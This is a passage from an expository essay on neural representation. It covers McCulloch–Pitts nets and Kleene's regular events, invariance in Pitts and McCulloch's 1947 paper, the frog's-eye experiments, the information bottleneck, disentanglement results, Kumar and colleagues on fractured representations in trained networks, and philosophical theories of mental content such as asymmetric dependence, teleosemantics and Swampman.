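Kleene gives a similar argument for loops, though his subject was the resources needed to build nets. Solomon Grundy burns his hand on a stove on Monday. A net without loops can preserve a trace of this only by passing a signal down a chain of relays, one for each half millisecond. To influence his behaviour fifty years later, the chain would need more than a trillion neurons, and the net would need further connections so that he also avoided the stove at every time in between. If Grundy lived longer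 than his chains could carry a signal, he would forget one day from the beginning of his life for each extra day at the end. A single self-exciting unit could keep him away from the stove for good because it does not record which Monday he was burned.

However, losing information does not by itself make an abstraction useful. An "or" unit that fires for dog heads and for thunder loses as much information as one that fires for dog heads facing left or right, but it groups things that no animal needs to treat alike. The argument in "Consequences" shows that abstraction loses information, but not which abstractions justify the loss.

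McCulloch and Pitts also offered everyday evidence that people cannot deduce the past from present brain activity. Eyewitnesses contradict one another, memories differ from records made at the time, and doctors struggle to tell organic disease from hysteria or malingering. The first two examples fit the theory less well than McCulloch and Pitts suggest. An observer who sees an "or" unit fire cannot tell which of three cases caused it, whereas witnesses who contradict each other have each settled on one account. Explaining the contradictions requires some source of error as well as lost information.

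McCulloch and Pitts concluded that, for psychiatrists, "for prognosis, history is never necessary". If the present state and wiring of a net determine what it will do under given stimulation, the patient's past adds nothing for someone who knows both. But as McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged a few lines later, many different nets could produce the same sample of behaviour, so a psychiatrist who sees only behaviour knows neither the net nor its state. For that psychiatrist, a patient's history may be some of the best evidence available.

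### When the net changes

The conclusions so far assume fixed wiring. If someone alters the net, McCulloch and Pitts argued, no theory or observation keeps even "its old defective reference to the facts". Suppose the threshold of the "or" unit rises from 1 to 2. The unit used to fire after either A or B had fired, and now it fires only after both have. The units it excites have not changed, so they respond to its firing as before, although that firing now corresponds to a different condition in the world. As evidence that "if our nets are undefined, our facts are undefined", they listed tinnitus (a ringing in the ears with no external sound), hallucinations, delusions and similar disturbances.

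The dependence on wiring follows from Theorem I, as the heat illusion had already shown, but calling the result a hallucination requires a further step. The altered unit fires correctly by its new formula and is wrong only by the old one, and McCulloch and Pitts gave no reason to keep the old formula as the standard. Learning also alters nets, and people generally count its results as knowledge. A fixed net with loops can imitate one that learns, but this does not separate learning from hallucination, because a loop can also imitate a neuron that becomes permanently active spontaneously, as McCulloch and Pitts remarked in the same passage. Such a neuron is a plausible model of tinnitus.

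McCulloch and Pitts ended this part of the argument with Immanuel Kant's "thing in itself", the object as it is apart from how it appears to a mind. Kant held that nobody can know it. They claimed that once the net is determined, the thing in itself "ceases to be unknowable". Piccinini finds the statement unclear and suggests that they meant a person who knew both the structure and the past activity of their own net. Such a person would have a record of what every input neuron had done, and so would not need to deduce the inputs. Knowing only the structure would not be enough, as McCulloch and Pitts say two paragraphs later, but it would let the person list exactly which inputs could have caused a given firing, such as the three cases for the "or" unit.

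### Which histories a net can distinguish

Kleene worked out exact limits on what a net can recover about its past. In a 1951 memorandum for the research organisation RAND, he reported that he found the 1943 treatment of loops obscure and had found an apparent counterexample to one of its formulas. The output of the net in his example depended on two neurons both having fired at the start, but the formula seemed to require only one. He therefore developed his own theory.

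A net of n neurons, counting the input neurons, has at most 2ⁿ states. Every possible past leads to one of these states, so the present state only shows which of at most 2ⁿ classes the past belongs to. If two pasts belong to the same class, the net responds identically to anything that happens afterwards. This bound quantifies what McCulloch and Pitts describe as incomplete and indefinite knowledge.

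Kleene then characterised the classes that are possible. By an "event" he meant any property of the input history up to the present. The starting points are definite events, which are patterns over a fixed number of moments, such as "N fired twice in a row". (A definite event may also specify that the pattern began at the very first moment.) From these one can build further events in three ways:

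- E or F occurred.
- F occurred, and E followed immediately.
- F occurred, and any number of repetitions of E followed, including none.

Kleene called any event built this way a regular event. "N fired at some time" is regular because it is a moment when N fired followed by any number of arbitrary moments. "N fired an odd number of times" is also regular. Kleene proved that for every regular event, some McCulloch–Pitts net, started in a suitable state, has a neuron that fires two steps after the event and at no other time. He also proved the converse, that any event that the state of such a net can represent is regular. The converse applies to every machine with finitely many parts that each have finitely many states, now called a finite automaton. McCulloch–Pitts neurons can therefore control any behaviour that other finite digital machines can. Programmers use the same three operations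 to write regular expressions, which are search patterns for text.

The event "N has fired at times 1, 4, 9 and the other perfect squares, and at no other times" is not regular. Suppose that some net could represent it. Let N fire at every square up to s² and then stop. The next square is (s+1)², so the pattern still holds for the next 2s moments, and the net must be in a "yes" state at each of them. If 2s is greater than the number of "yes" states, one of them must occur twice. The input is now constant, so each state determines the next, and the net repeats a cycle of "yes" states forever. It is therefore still in a "yes" state at time (s+1)², when N has failed to fire and the answer should be "no". A net of ten neurons has at most 1,024 states, so it must fail by the time the gaps between squares are that long. A larger net would fail in the same way, but later.

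### Why the nets are not Turing machines

A machine that can count without limit can handle the squares. Alan Turing's abstract computer, introduced in 1936, has a controller with finitely many states and an unlimited tape on which it can write and read symbols. Writers often credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. Piccinini quotes the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Idan Segev making this claim in 2000, and finds the same claim in a letter McCulloch wrote in 1948.

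McCulloch and Pitts claimed in 1943 that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and suitable motor outputs can compute what a Turing machine can, and that without the tape, even a net with loops can compute only part of this. They said this was easy to show but gave no proof. Kleene's theorem confirms the limitation, because a machine with unlimited tape has no fixed bound on its number of states and so is not a finite automaton. Dehghani concedes that one can build a larger net for each larger problem, or connect a net to an external memory that can grow. In both cases the extra power comes from outside any single fixed net.

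The limit may not matter much for a theory of brains. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, thought finite machines approximate physical ones better than Turing machines do, and doubted that the additional functions Turing machines can compute were of much practical use. But finiteness becomes a problem if each mental state must be a separate machine state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports an objection that Ned Block and Jerry Fodor raised in 1972 against a later theory of this kind. People seem able, in principle, to think infinitely many propositions, limited only by lifespan and memory, but a finite machine does not have a state for each one. A net in which every proposition needs its own neuron has the same problem, because its number of neurons is fixed.

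### Whether firing is "inherently propositional"

So far, this section has covered which pasts are compatible with a network's current state. McCulloch and Pitts went further, claiming that all mental events have an "intentional" character, meaning that they are about something, because a neuron's activity is "inherently propositional". They reasoned that a neuron either fires or doesn't, just as a proposition is either true or false, and that the relations between firings match those of propositional logic.

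Piccinini objects that mapping inferences onto pulses does not give the pulses content, and an ordinary electrical circuit supports his objection. If two switches are wired in series, a lamp lights only when both are closed. This matches "and", but nobody thinks the lamp asserts anything. Claude Shannon applied the same logical algebra to relay circuits in 1938.

The physical facts about a unit do not by themselves determine which proposition it expresses. A unit that is silent only when both its inputs are silent computes "or" if firing means "true". But Kleene sometimes let a neuron's silence represent an event, and if silence means "true" throughout, the same unit computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true.

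McCulloch gave another argument in his 1942 letter. A neuron gets its energy from its own metabolism, and the stimulus merely triggers it. He thought such a reaction is related to its cause as a proposition is related to what it proposes. This explains how a pulse can be a separate event that indicates a stimulus, rather than the stimulus passed along. But releasing stored energy when triggered isn't enough to make a reaction like a proposition, since a mousetrap does the same. The argument also leaves no room for falsehood, because every firing in a net without malfunctions corresponds to a true proposition. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never explicitly posed the problem of how mental states get their content, and that writers on computational theories of mind took it up only in the late 1960s.

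Dehghani's reading of the propositions as "a formal semantics assigned by an analyst" avoids these difficulties, because an analyst may read the unit above as "or" or as "and", whichever is convenient. But it gives up much of McCulloch and Pitts's aim, which, as Piccinini argues in the blog post *Did McCulloch and Pitts 1943 Offer a Theory of Cognition*, was to explain mind, knowledge and ideas. If the meanings come from an analyst, the calculus cannot explain how the analyst's own thoughts come to mean anything.

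If someone knows a net's wiring and starting state, a neuron's firing is evidence that narrows the possible input histories to a definite class. Kleene's theorem specifies which classes a net can single out. But claiming that the firing represents that class for the animal also requires a reason to count some causes of the firing as correct and others as mistakes, which the calculus does not provide.

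## What a representation should keep and what it should discard

The 1943 calculus gives no reason to group left-facing dog heads with right-facing ones rather than with thunder. *How We Know Universals* (Pitts and McCulloch, 1947) proposed a way to build networks that ignore chosen differences. People recognise a chord in any key and a square at any size. Pitts and McCulloch treated all presentations of one form as a family whose members turn into one another under transformations such as changes in pitch, position or size. A network that recognises the form should give the same output for every member.

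### Averaging over what does not matter

Their method starts from any measurement of the input. The network applies each transformation to the input, takes the measurement each time and averages the results. If x is the input, f the measurement and G a set of N transformations, the average is:

a(x) = (1/N) Σ f(Tx), with one term for each transformation T in G

This average is invariant if the transformations form a group, meaning that doing nothing counts as one of them, any two in succession amount to another one, and each has an inverse. If one of them has already been applied to the input, applying all N transformations produces the same N versions in a different order, so the average doesn't change.

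A ring of four lamps makes a small example. Write 1 for a lamp that is on and 0 for one that is off, and suppose that rotating the ring makes no difference. The pattern 1100 has two neighbouring lamps on, and its four rotations are 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. The pattern 1010 has two opposite lamps on, and its rotations are 1010, 0101, 1010 and 0101. Bit 1 is on in two of the four rotations in both cases, so averaging "bit 1 is on" gives 1/2 for both patterns. Bits 1 and 2 are both on in one rotation of the first pattern and in none of the second, so averaging that measurement gives 1/4 and 0. Up to rotation there are only six patterns:

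| Pattern | Average of "bit 1 is on" | Average of "bits 1 and 2 are both on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1110 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 |

Both averages are perfectly invariant, but neither is enough alone. The first only counts lit lamps, so it gives 1100 and 1010 the same value. The second separates those two but gives 0 for three different patterns. Together, the averages distinguish all six patterns.

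Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a unit that never fires is invariant to everything. The measurement must also preserve the differences that matter. Pitts and McCulloch recognised this, and noted that a complete description of a figure generally requires a collection of averages with as many dimensions as the original input. An animal that doesn't need complete information can manage with fewer.

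The choice of transformations can also be wrong. If the ring shows where a sound comes from, with 1000 for north and 0100 for east, both averages are the same for every direction, and an animal that relied on them could not turn towards the sound. Dehghani warns that averaging can discard information that is relevant to the task. He contrasts invariance with equivariance, where the representation changes in step with the input. For example, activity on a map of the visual field moves when the object moves. If the early stages are equivariant, one later stage can average out position for its purpose while another still uses it.

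### Circuits for recognising a form

The most direct circuit would have a separate copy of the input sheet for every transformation, each with its own circuits for every measurement. Pitts and McCulloch thought this usually required an implausible number of neurons. They proposed showing the transformed versions one after another to a single set of measuring circuits, which takes longer but uses fewer neurons. They called this trade the "exchangeability of time and space".

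In the auditory cortex, position corresponds to pitch, and every octave spans the same distance, as on a piano keyboard. Transposing a chord therefore slides its pattern along the cortex. Pitts and McCulloch suggested that the incoming fibres slant upwards, so that each level of the cortex holds the pattern shifted by a different amount, and that a wave of excitation activates the levels one at a time. They identified this wave with the alpha rhythm, a regular electrical oscillation of the brain. They proposed that vision uses a similar scan through sizes. They presented these ideas as hypotheses for anatomists to check, and wrote that even mistaken ones would illustrate what kind of circuit can recognise a form.

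Their second mechanism converts the input to a standard form. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, computes the centre of brightness in the visual field and drives the eye muscles until the gaze points there. A square ends up in the centre of view wherever it first appears, so the later stages receive the same image. The same feedback works for other transformations if the system can measure how far the input is from the standard and keep reducing the difference.

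Unlike averaging, this process can preserve the square's position, because the direction of the gaze now indicates where the square was. But Dehghani lists several problems with feedback: a symmetrical object can have more than one equally good standard position, an estimate can jump between them, and a loop with too much delay or gain can become unstable.

Neither mechanism has to produce anything that looks like the form it recognises. Pitts and McCulloch wrote that an invariant output rarely resembles its object more closely than "a man's name does his face". They imagined a sheet of neurons that responds only to corners and accumulates its responses while the image of a square grows and shrinks. The corners would trace four spokes from a centre, and this cross-like pattern would represent "square" at any size. They directed the example partly at the Gestalt psychologists, who expected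 the brain to depict a figure in order to know it.

### What a frog's eye leaves out

McCulloch and Pitts later helped investigate which differences a real visual system ignores. Their 1959 paper with Lettvin and Maturana, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, questioned the assumption that the eye sends the brain a kind of copy of the light falling on it. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the retina with small spots of light. A spot can show that a cell responds to brightening or dimming, but it is poorly suited to revealing a response to shape.

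Lettvin and colleagues placed a fine metal electrode in a leopard frog's optic nerve, or in the superior colliculus, where the nerve's fibres end. The frog faced the inside of a hemisphere 14 inches across, and the researchers used magnets to move objects over the inner surface. For each fibre, they looked for the stimulus that made it fire most, then varied the stimulus's other properties to find out which made little difference.

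They found four main kinds of fibre. The last column gives the approximate width of the receptive field, the area of the view in which a fibre responds.

| Operation | What makes the fibre fire | What makes little or no difference | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that enters the field, even after it stops | The edge's shape, the object's size, and whether it is lighter or darker than the background | 2° |
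| Net convexity | A small dark object, or the corner of a larger one, that moves into the field | Movement of the background, and how much darker the object is | 7° |
| Moving edge | Any edge moving through the field, especially a fast one | The length of the edge, and which side of it is darker | 12° |
| Net dimming | A fall in brightness, or a large dark object | The general level of light before the fall | 15° |

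All four kinds of fibre responded in much the same way when the experimenters cut the light to less than a three-hundredth of its original level. The convexity fibres were the most selective. They did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark square, but they did respond if the square entered corner first. They did not fire when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, and stopped responding when the object was stuck to the picture and both moved together.

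The fibres preserve position. Each kind covers the whole retina, and the four kinds end in four layers of the colliculus. Each layer is a map of the visual field, and the maps are aligned. In Dehghani's terms, this arrangement is equivariant to position, and it is also nearly invariant to illumination. It suits an animal that has to strike at a small moving thing in bright or dim light.

Lettvin and colleagues described their work as an outgrowth of the 1947 paper, but the operations they found made it unlikely that a frog's brain goes on to scan through different sizes, a mechanism from that paper. They pointed out that the 1947 circuits were meant for a kind of form recognition that frogs do not have.

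A frog's vision also has a drawback, since the frog will starve among food that does not move. Some information about still objects does reach its brain, because a contrast fibre in the retina keeps firing after an edge has stopped moving. The frog's failure to eat probably depends on what later stages do with that information.

The table omits intermediate cases that Lettvin and colleagues found between the first two groups, and a few other fibres that measured darkness over a wide area. They also decided against measuring responses to every possible pattern, because patterns vary in too many independent ways, so the evidence that a fibre ignores something is limited to the range of stimuli they tried. They were tempted to call the convexity fibres "bug perceivers", which goes beyond listing what the fibres ignore to claiming what their firing represents.

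### Keeping only what a task needs

For an artificial network, someone can state the task exactly, and this makes it possible to define the ideal amount of information. Baker and colleagues describe the ideal behind the information bottleneck, a principle used in machine learning. The best representation contains as much task-relevant information as the input does, which is called sufficiency, and no other information, which is called minimality. Let X be the input, Y the answer the task requires and R the representation. Using mutual information, R is sufficient if I(R;Y) = I(X;Y), and it is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;R). The information bottleneck trades the two aims against each other by choosing the R that minimises:

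I(X;R) − β·I(R;Y)

The first term is the number of bits R keeps about the input. The second is a reward for keeping relevant bits, and β sets the size of the reward.

Suppose each picture shows a shape that is large or small and dark or light. Each property is a fair coin toss, independent of the other, so a picture contains 2 bits. The task is to report the size.

| What R keeps | I(X;R) | I(R;Y) | Quantity to minimise | Value if β = 2 |
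|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | −1 |
| Darkness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 0 |

Keeping only the size is best when β = 2, and for any other β above 1. When β is below 1, the reward for the relevant bit is smaller than the penalty for keeping it, so the best representation keeps nothing.

If all sixteen settings of the ring of lamps are equally likely, the input contains 4 bits, but identifying the pattern regardless of rotation takes only about 2.38. The two averages together carry exactly that information, so they are sufficient and minimal for the task. The average of "bit 1 is on" alone carries only about 2.03 bits because it doesn't distinguish 1100 from 1010.

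If the task changes from size to darkness, a representation that kept only the size contains zero bits of information about the answer, so a later stage can do no better than guess, however powerful it is. The representation that kept both properties scored worse on the first task, but it contains the information needed to answer both questions perfectly.

A feature can also be relevant only in combination with another. Suppose the new question is whether the shape is large or dark but not both. Answering it requires the size, yet the size alone again carries zero bits about the answer, because a large shape is equally likely to be dark or light. Minimality is therefore a sensible aim when the task is settled but risky otherwise. Defining Y to include every task that might arise removes the risk, but if those tasks could concern anything in the input, R has to keep the whole input.

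The formula also doesn't measure format. One representation might store size and darkness, and another might store size and the "exactly one" bit, which is on if the shape is large or dark but not both. Either one identifies the picture, so both contain 2 bits and receive the same score on every task. But to recover darkness from the second, a later stage must compute the XOR of its two bits, which no single threshold unit can do. Poldrack points out that representation learning, unlike rewriting 8 as binary 1000, aims to restructure information so that a particular task becomes easier. The information bottleneck measures how much relevant information remains, but not this restructuring.

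### Giving each factor its own place

Disentanglement is a standard for a representation's format. It requires each independent factor behind the data to have its own part of the representation, so that changing one factor changes only that part. Storing size and darkness separately meets this standard, but storing size and the "exactly one" bit does not, because changing the shape's size flips both stored bits.

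Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network cannot, in general, discover the factors from unlabelled examples without further assumptions about the data or the model. The two-bit pictures show why. Size and darkness are independent fair bits, but so are size and the "exactly one" bit. A program could generate the same four pictures, each equally often, from either pair. So even an unlimited supply of unlabelled pictures contains no evidence that darkness is the real factor and the "exactly one" bit is the mixture.

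The theorem concerns continuous factors, for which there is a similar construction. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated factors u are also independent and follow the same bell curve, although each mixes both of the original factors. Any generator that makes images from z can make exactly the same images from u by first rotating u back to z. Locatello and colleagues proved that such thoroughly mixed alternatives exist for independent factors in general, not only for bell curves. Since the alternatives produce identical data, collecting more data doesn't help tell them apart.

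Later researchers accepted the proof and looked for realistic assumptions under which it would not apply. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) uses pairs of examples that share some of their factors. For example, the two pictures in each pair might be known to differ in only one factor, either size or darkness. If the representation stores size and darkness, every pair differs in one stored bit. If it stores size and the "exactly one" bit, pairs that differ in size differ in both bits. The pairs therefore show which representation is entangled, without anyone having to name the factors.

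Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, did not use pairs. They assumed instead that the process that turns factors into data preserves small distances, and that the factors do not follow bell curves. The first assumption leaves few alternatives besides rotations. The second rules out the rotations, because mixing two independent factors by rotation generally makes them dependent unless they follow bell curves.

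Both replies use information about the factors that does not come from unlabelled examples. Whether a change alters one factor or two depends on what the factors are, so whoever collects the pairs has already partly chosen the factors. The assumption about distances replaces this choice with a claim about how the world generates the data, and that claim may be false for real images.

### The same picture from different networks

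Researchers usually assess disentanglement by looking at a representation's coordinates. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how an entire network builds its output. It challenges the assumption that a network that performs better must have better internal representations.

The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen images and chose favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them to produce the next fifteen. Each network draws one image. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished image therefore shows the network's output for every input, and the activations of any inner unit also form an image.

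Kumar and colleagues took three evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote them in ordinary layers without changing what they compute. They then trained networks with the same architectures, starting from random weights, to reproduce the pictures. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error through many small changes to the weights. The trained network's skull looked identical to the original.

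The inner units of the two networks differed. In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and some units corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. The whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry seemed to appear only at the output and in none of the twelve inner layers. Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, such as drawing the two sides of the skull, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. They called the opposite ideal a unified, factored representation.

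They also varied single weights and watched the image change. In the evolved networks, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth, another made it wink, and a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually smeared the picture or broke its symmetry. The researchers selected the examples they printed, but published the full set. These interventions are better evidence than the pictures of inner units because they show what the parts of each network do. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the general lesson in causal terms, which is that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still differ under intervention.

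One objection is that examining units one at a time may hide an orderly structure spread over many units. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined other combinations of units and also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how one describes the units. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. They also found the disorder in trained networks made only of ReLU units.

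A harder problem is that the comparison was uneven. The skull came from a long series of human choices, and people tend to like symmetry. Its ancestors were symmetrical well before they resembled a skull. The other network was trained on one finished picture, and nothing in its training rewarded the ability to make the skull wink. The experiment proves that networks with very different internals can produce identical outputs, but it can't show how often ordinary training has this result. Gradient descent isn't necessarily the cause, either. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder to reproduce fixed target images without human guidance, and the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals.

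Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is weaker. In all three trials, GPT-3 (2020) correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but wrongly answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. Kumar and colleagues took the GPT-3 result as clear evidence that the model used different algorithms for different objects. But it might equally have had one adding mechanism and an earlier step that handled the animals badly, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

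GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues replied that its internal representations might still be fractured, since the network trained to draw the skull also produced flawless output. That is fair, but it means the hypothesis gains support from wrong answers but loses none from right ones. Testing it properly requires examining the models' internal representations.

Two follow-ups suggest that training can do better. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions for such pictures within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities. The experiments did not include transformers, the architecture behind language models, because nobody has established what a well-organised solution would look like in a transformer.

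Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. Alongside the main network they trained a small second network to compress the main network's activations and reconstruct them. In one version, it had to squeeze a unit's responses to all the pixels into two numbers. The main network then minimised a combined loss:

error on the task + λ × error in reconstructing its activations

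Here λ sets the weight of the second aim. Rescaling the activations to a standard size stopped the main network from lowering the reconstruction error just by shrinking them. The second network learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best. This kept it from adapting to the main network's disorder, so the main network had to become more regular.

With this penalty, a network trained on the butterfly developed internal patterns that followed the picture's structure more closely. The penalty rewards something close to this, so a test on arithmetic is more informative. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. In a typical run without the penalty, it mastered the training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the best version of the penalty, the median run solved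 new ones in about a twelfth as many steps. This comparison leaves out the extra computation that the second network adds to each step. The test also favours the penalty, since modular arithmetic is about as regular as a task can be. Still, the result links regular internal patterns to success on unseen examples, which the skull alone could not do.

### How the standards differ

The standards apply to different things and depend on different choices.

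| Standard | What it requires | What someone must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The same response to every version of a form | The transformations to ignore |
| Sufficiency and minimality | All the information the task needs, and no more | The task |
| Disentanglement | A separate place for each factor | The factors |
| Unified, factored representation | One mechanism for each regularity, without interference | The regularities that count |

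Only the information bottleneck includes the task in its formula, so a representation that is perfect for one task can be useless for another. Invariance depends on the task less explicitly. For example, the rotation of a ring of lamps is irrelevant if the lamps show a pattern but essential if they show where a sound comes from. Disentanglement needs no task once someone has fixed the factors, which is part of its appeal for systems that will face unspecified tasks.

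Kumar and colleagues also have such systems in mind, but their standard still depends on human purposes. A wink, but not a smear, counts as a meaningful change to an image of a skull because of which variations people find worthwhile.

The standards can also conflict. If the task is to report size, the minimal representation drops darkness, while a disentangled representation of both factors keeps it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might not have separate controls for the eye and jaw, since a still picture doesn't need them. A designer who expects to animate the skull would have a reason to include them.

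## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

Deciding whether the frog's convexity fibres are "bug perceivers" requires a theory of content, which explains how states come to stand for things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) distinguishes two questions that such a theory should answer: why a state represents anything at all, and why it represents one thing rather than another.

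Most of these theorists also accept that they may not use meaning to explain meaning. The sign "%" means percent because people agreed to use it that way, but thoughts cannot all get their content by agreement, since people need thoughts to agree on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls content like that of "%" derived and content like that of thoughts underived. If a trained network has only derived content, its states mean whatever the people who label them decide, as on Dehghani's reading of McCulloch–Pitts nets.

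### Causes, and the horse mistaken for a dog

A photograph of Judy looks equally like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a picture of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. The older idea that a representation resembles its object cannot explain this. Examples like this suggest that what a representation is about depends on what caused it. The crudest causal theory holds that a state represents dogs if dogs, and only dogs, cause it.

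The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the main difficulty the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a brain state that occurs whenever someone sees a dog. One evening, a horse in poor light triggers the same state. We would normally say the person mistook the horse for a dog. But the horse is now one of the state's causes, so by the crude theory the state represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and it was correct. As with the rat that barely touched the rough plate, the content widens to include the cause of the mistake.

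A second difficulty is that a state can have more than one reliable cause in the same causal chain. A dog affects the brain by reflecting light onto the retina, and the resulting pattern there causes the state as reliably as the dog does. Baker and colleagues give a similar example from the visual cortex, where a single neuron's firing correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. Correlation gives no reason to say that the firing represents one of these rather than another.

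One reply is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Requiring good light excludes a horse seen in poor light, and requiring sobriety excludes LSD, which might also trigger the state. But the retinal pattern still triggers the state in normal conditions, and so does the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", even with no dog present. Fodor added that even if only dogs trigger the state in good light, its content might be "dog in good light".

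Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, determines what a state represents by considering what would happen if each causal connection were cut. A set of philosophy notes, *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), illustrates it with mice and the shrews that people mistake for them. If mice did not cause the "mouse" state, shrews wouldn't either, but if shrews did not cause it, mice still would. In the same way, horses trigger the dog state only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if horses did not. The state therefore represents dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it.

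This handles the horse case well, but its implications for the retina are less clear. Dogs trigger the state only through retinal patterns, so if no pattern could trigger it, dogs couldn't either, which seems to make the patterns the content. A defender can answer that dogs produce countless patterns and no particular one is necessary. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* calls Fodor's theory probably the best-known causal theory of content, but objects that Fodor cannot restrict the discussion to hypothetical cases in which his conditions for content hold.

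### What the state is for

Teleosemantic theories also appeal to a state's function. Most of them define a part's biological function as whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection to preserve them. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so we can call the gland faulty. Likewise, if the dog state has the function of responding to dogs, its response to a horse is an error, however often it happens.

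Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He also found a problem with this proposal. Some sea bacteria thrive only where there is little oxygen, and tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which steers them down to oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where the mud is if their function is to indicate the mud, but they have made no error if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't settle which function they have, because it favoured both, since the magnets indicated the mud by indicating the field.

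Dretske suggested that an animal's internal state has determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Otherwise, the content could be a fixed list of signals instead of the thing itself. This requirement would deny content to innate senses, and he appears to have later dropped it as a general requirement.

The frog's detector is the standard test case because three answers seem reasonable. Ruth Millikan starts from how the rest of the animal uses the signal. The signal triggers the tongue, which helped frogs survive by feeding them only when food was there, so she concludes that the signal represents food. Karen Neander starts from what the visual system responds to. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that an animal has, and a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, so she concludes that the signal represents something small, dark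 and moving. For Manolo Martínez, the signal represents the natural kind that explains why these visible properties so often occur together with nutrition, which is something like "fly".

The three answers disagree about when the frog has made a mistake:

| What the frog snaps at | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small edible beetle | mistake | correct | correct |
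| A rolling pellet | mistake | mistake | correct |
| An experimenter's hand | mistake | mistake | mistake |

(Frogs with certain brain injuries do try to catch the experimenter's hand, so even Neander's content allows for mistakes.)

Critics say the contents that Millikan's theory assigns are too specific. An infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow nearby. If the content is everything that had to be true for the frog to benefit, it seems to be "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of indicating them. This makes content depend partly on what the eye can detect, which is Neander's starting point.

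Neander's theory has a different limitation, which is that it applies only to things that can cause an internal state. It can't explain a thought about tomorrow, because tomorrow can't cause a thought today. She offered the theory only for perception, which avoids this counterexample but leaves most human concepts unexplained.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think the frog's signal has no exact content and see no harm in that. Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, is more pessimistic, arguing that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as precise as we assume mental representations have. The imprecision is harmless in a pond where nearly every small, dark, moving thing is edible, but it starts to matter when someone fills the pond with pellets or moves a trained network to data unlike its training set.

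### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical beings can differ in what they think. Donald Davidson described an extreme case in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy chats with Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd. But neither evolution nor learning produced it, so standard teleosemantic theories imply that none of its states is about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

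Millikan and Neander answer that the intuition is wrong. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, although it couldn't, and content might likewise have a hidden nature, namely its history. Others deny that content depends on history. Bence Nanay, for instance, defines a part's function by what would help the organism, regardless of what helped its ancestors.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory also relies on a system's history, but on much less of it. Under this theory, a system has representations if it meets three conditions. First, it produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to various inputs and in various circumstances. Second, something has stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. Third, the internal states that produce the outcome carry information about relevant features of the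 world or correspond to them in structure. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition. A plant that also closes them when the light changes only just meets it.

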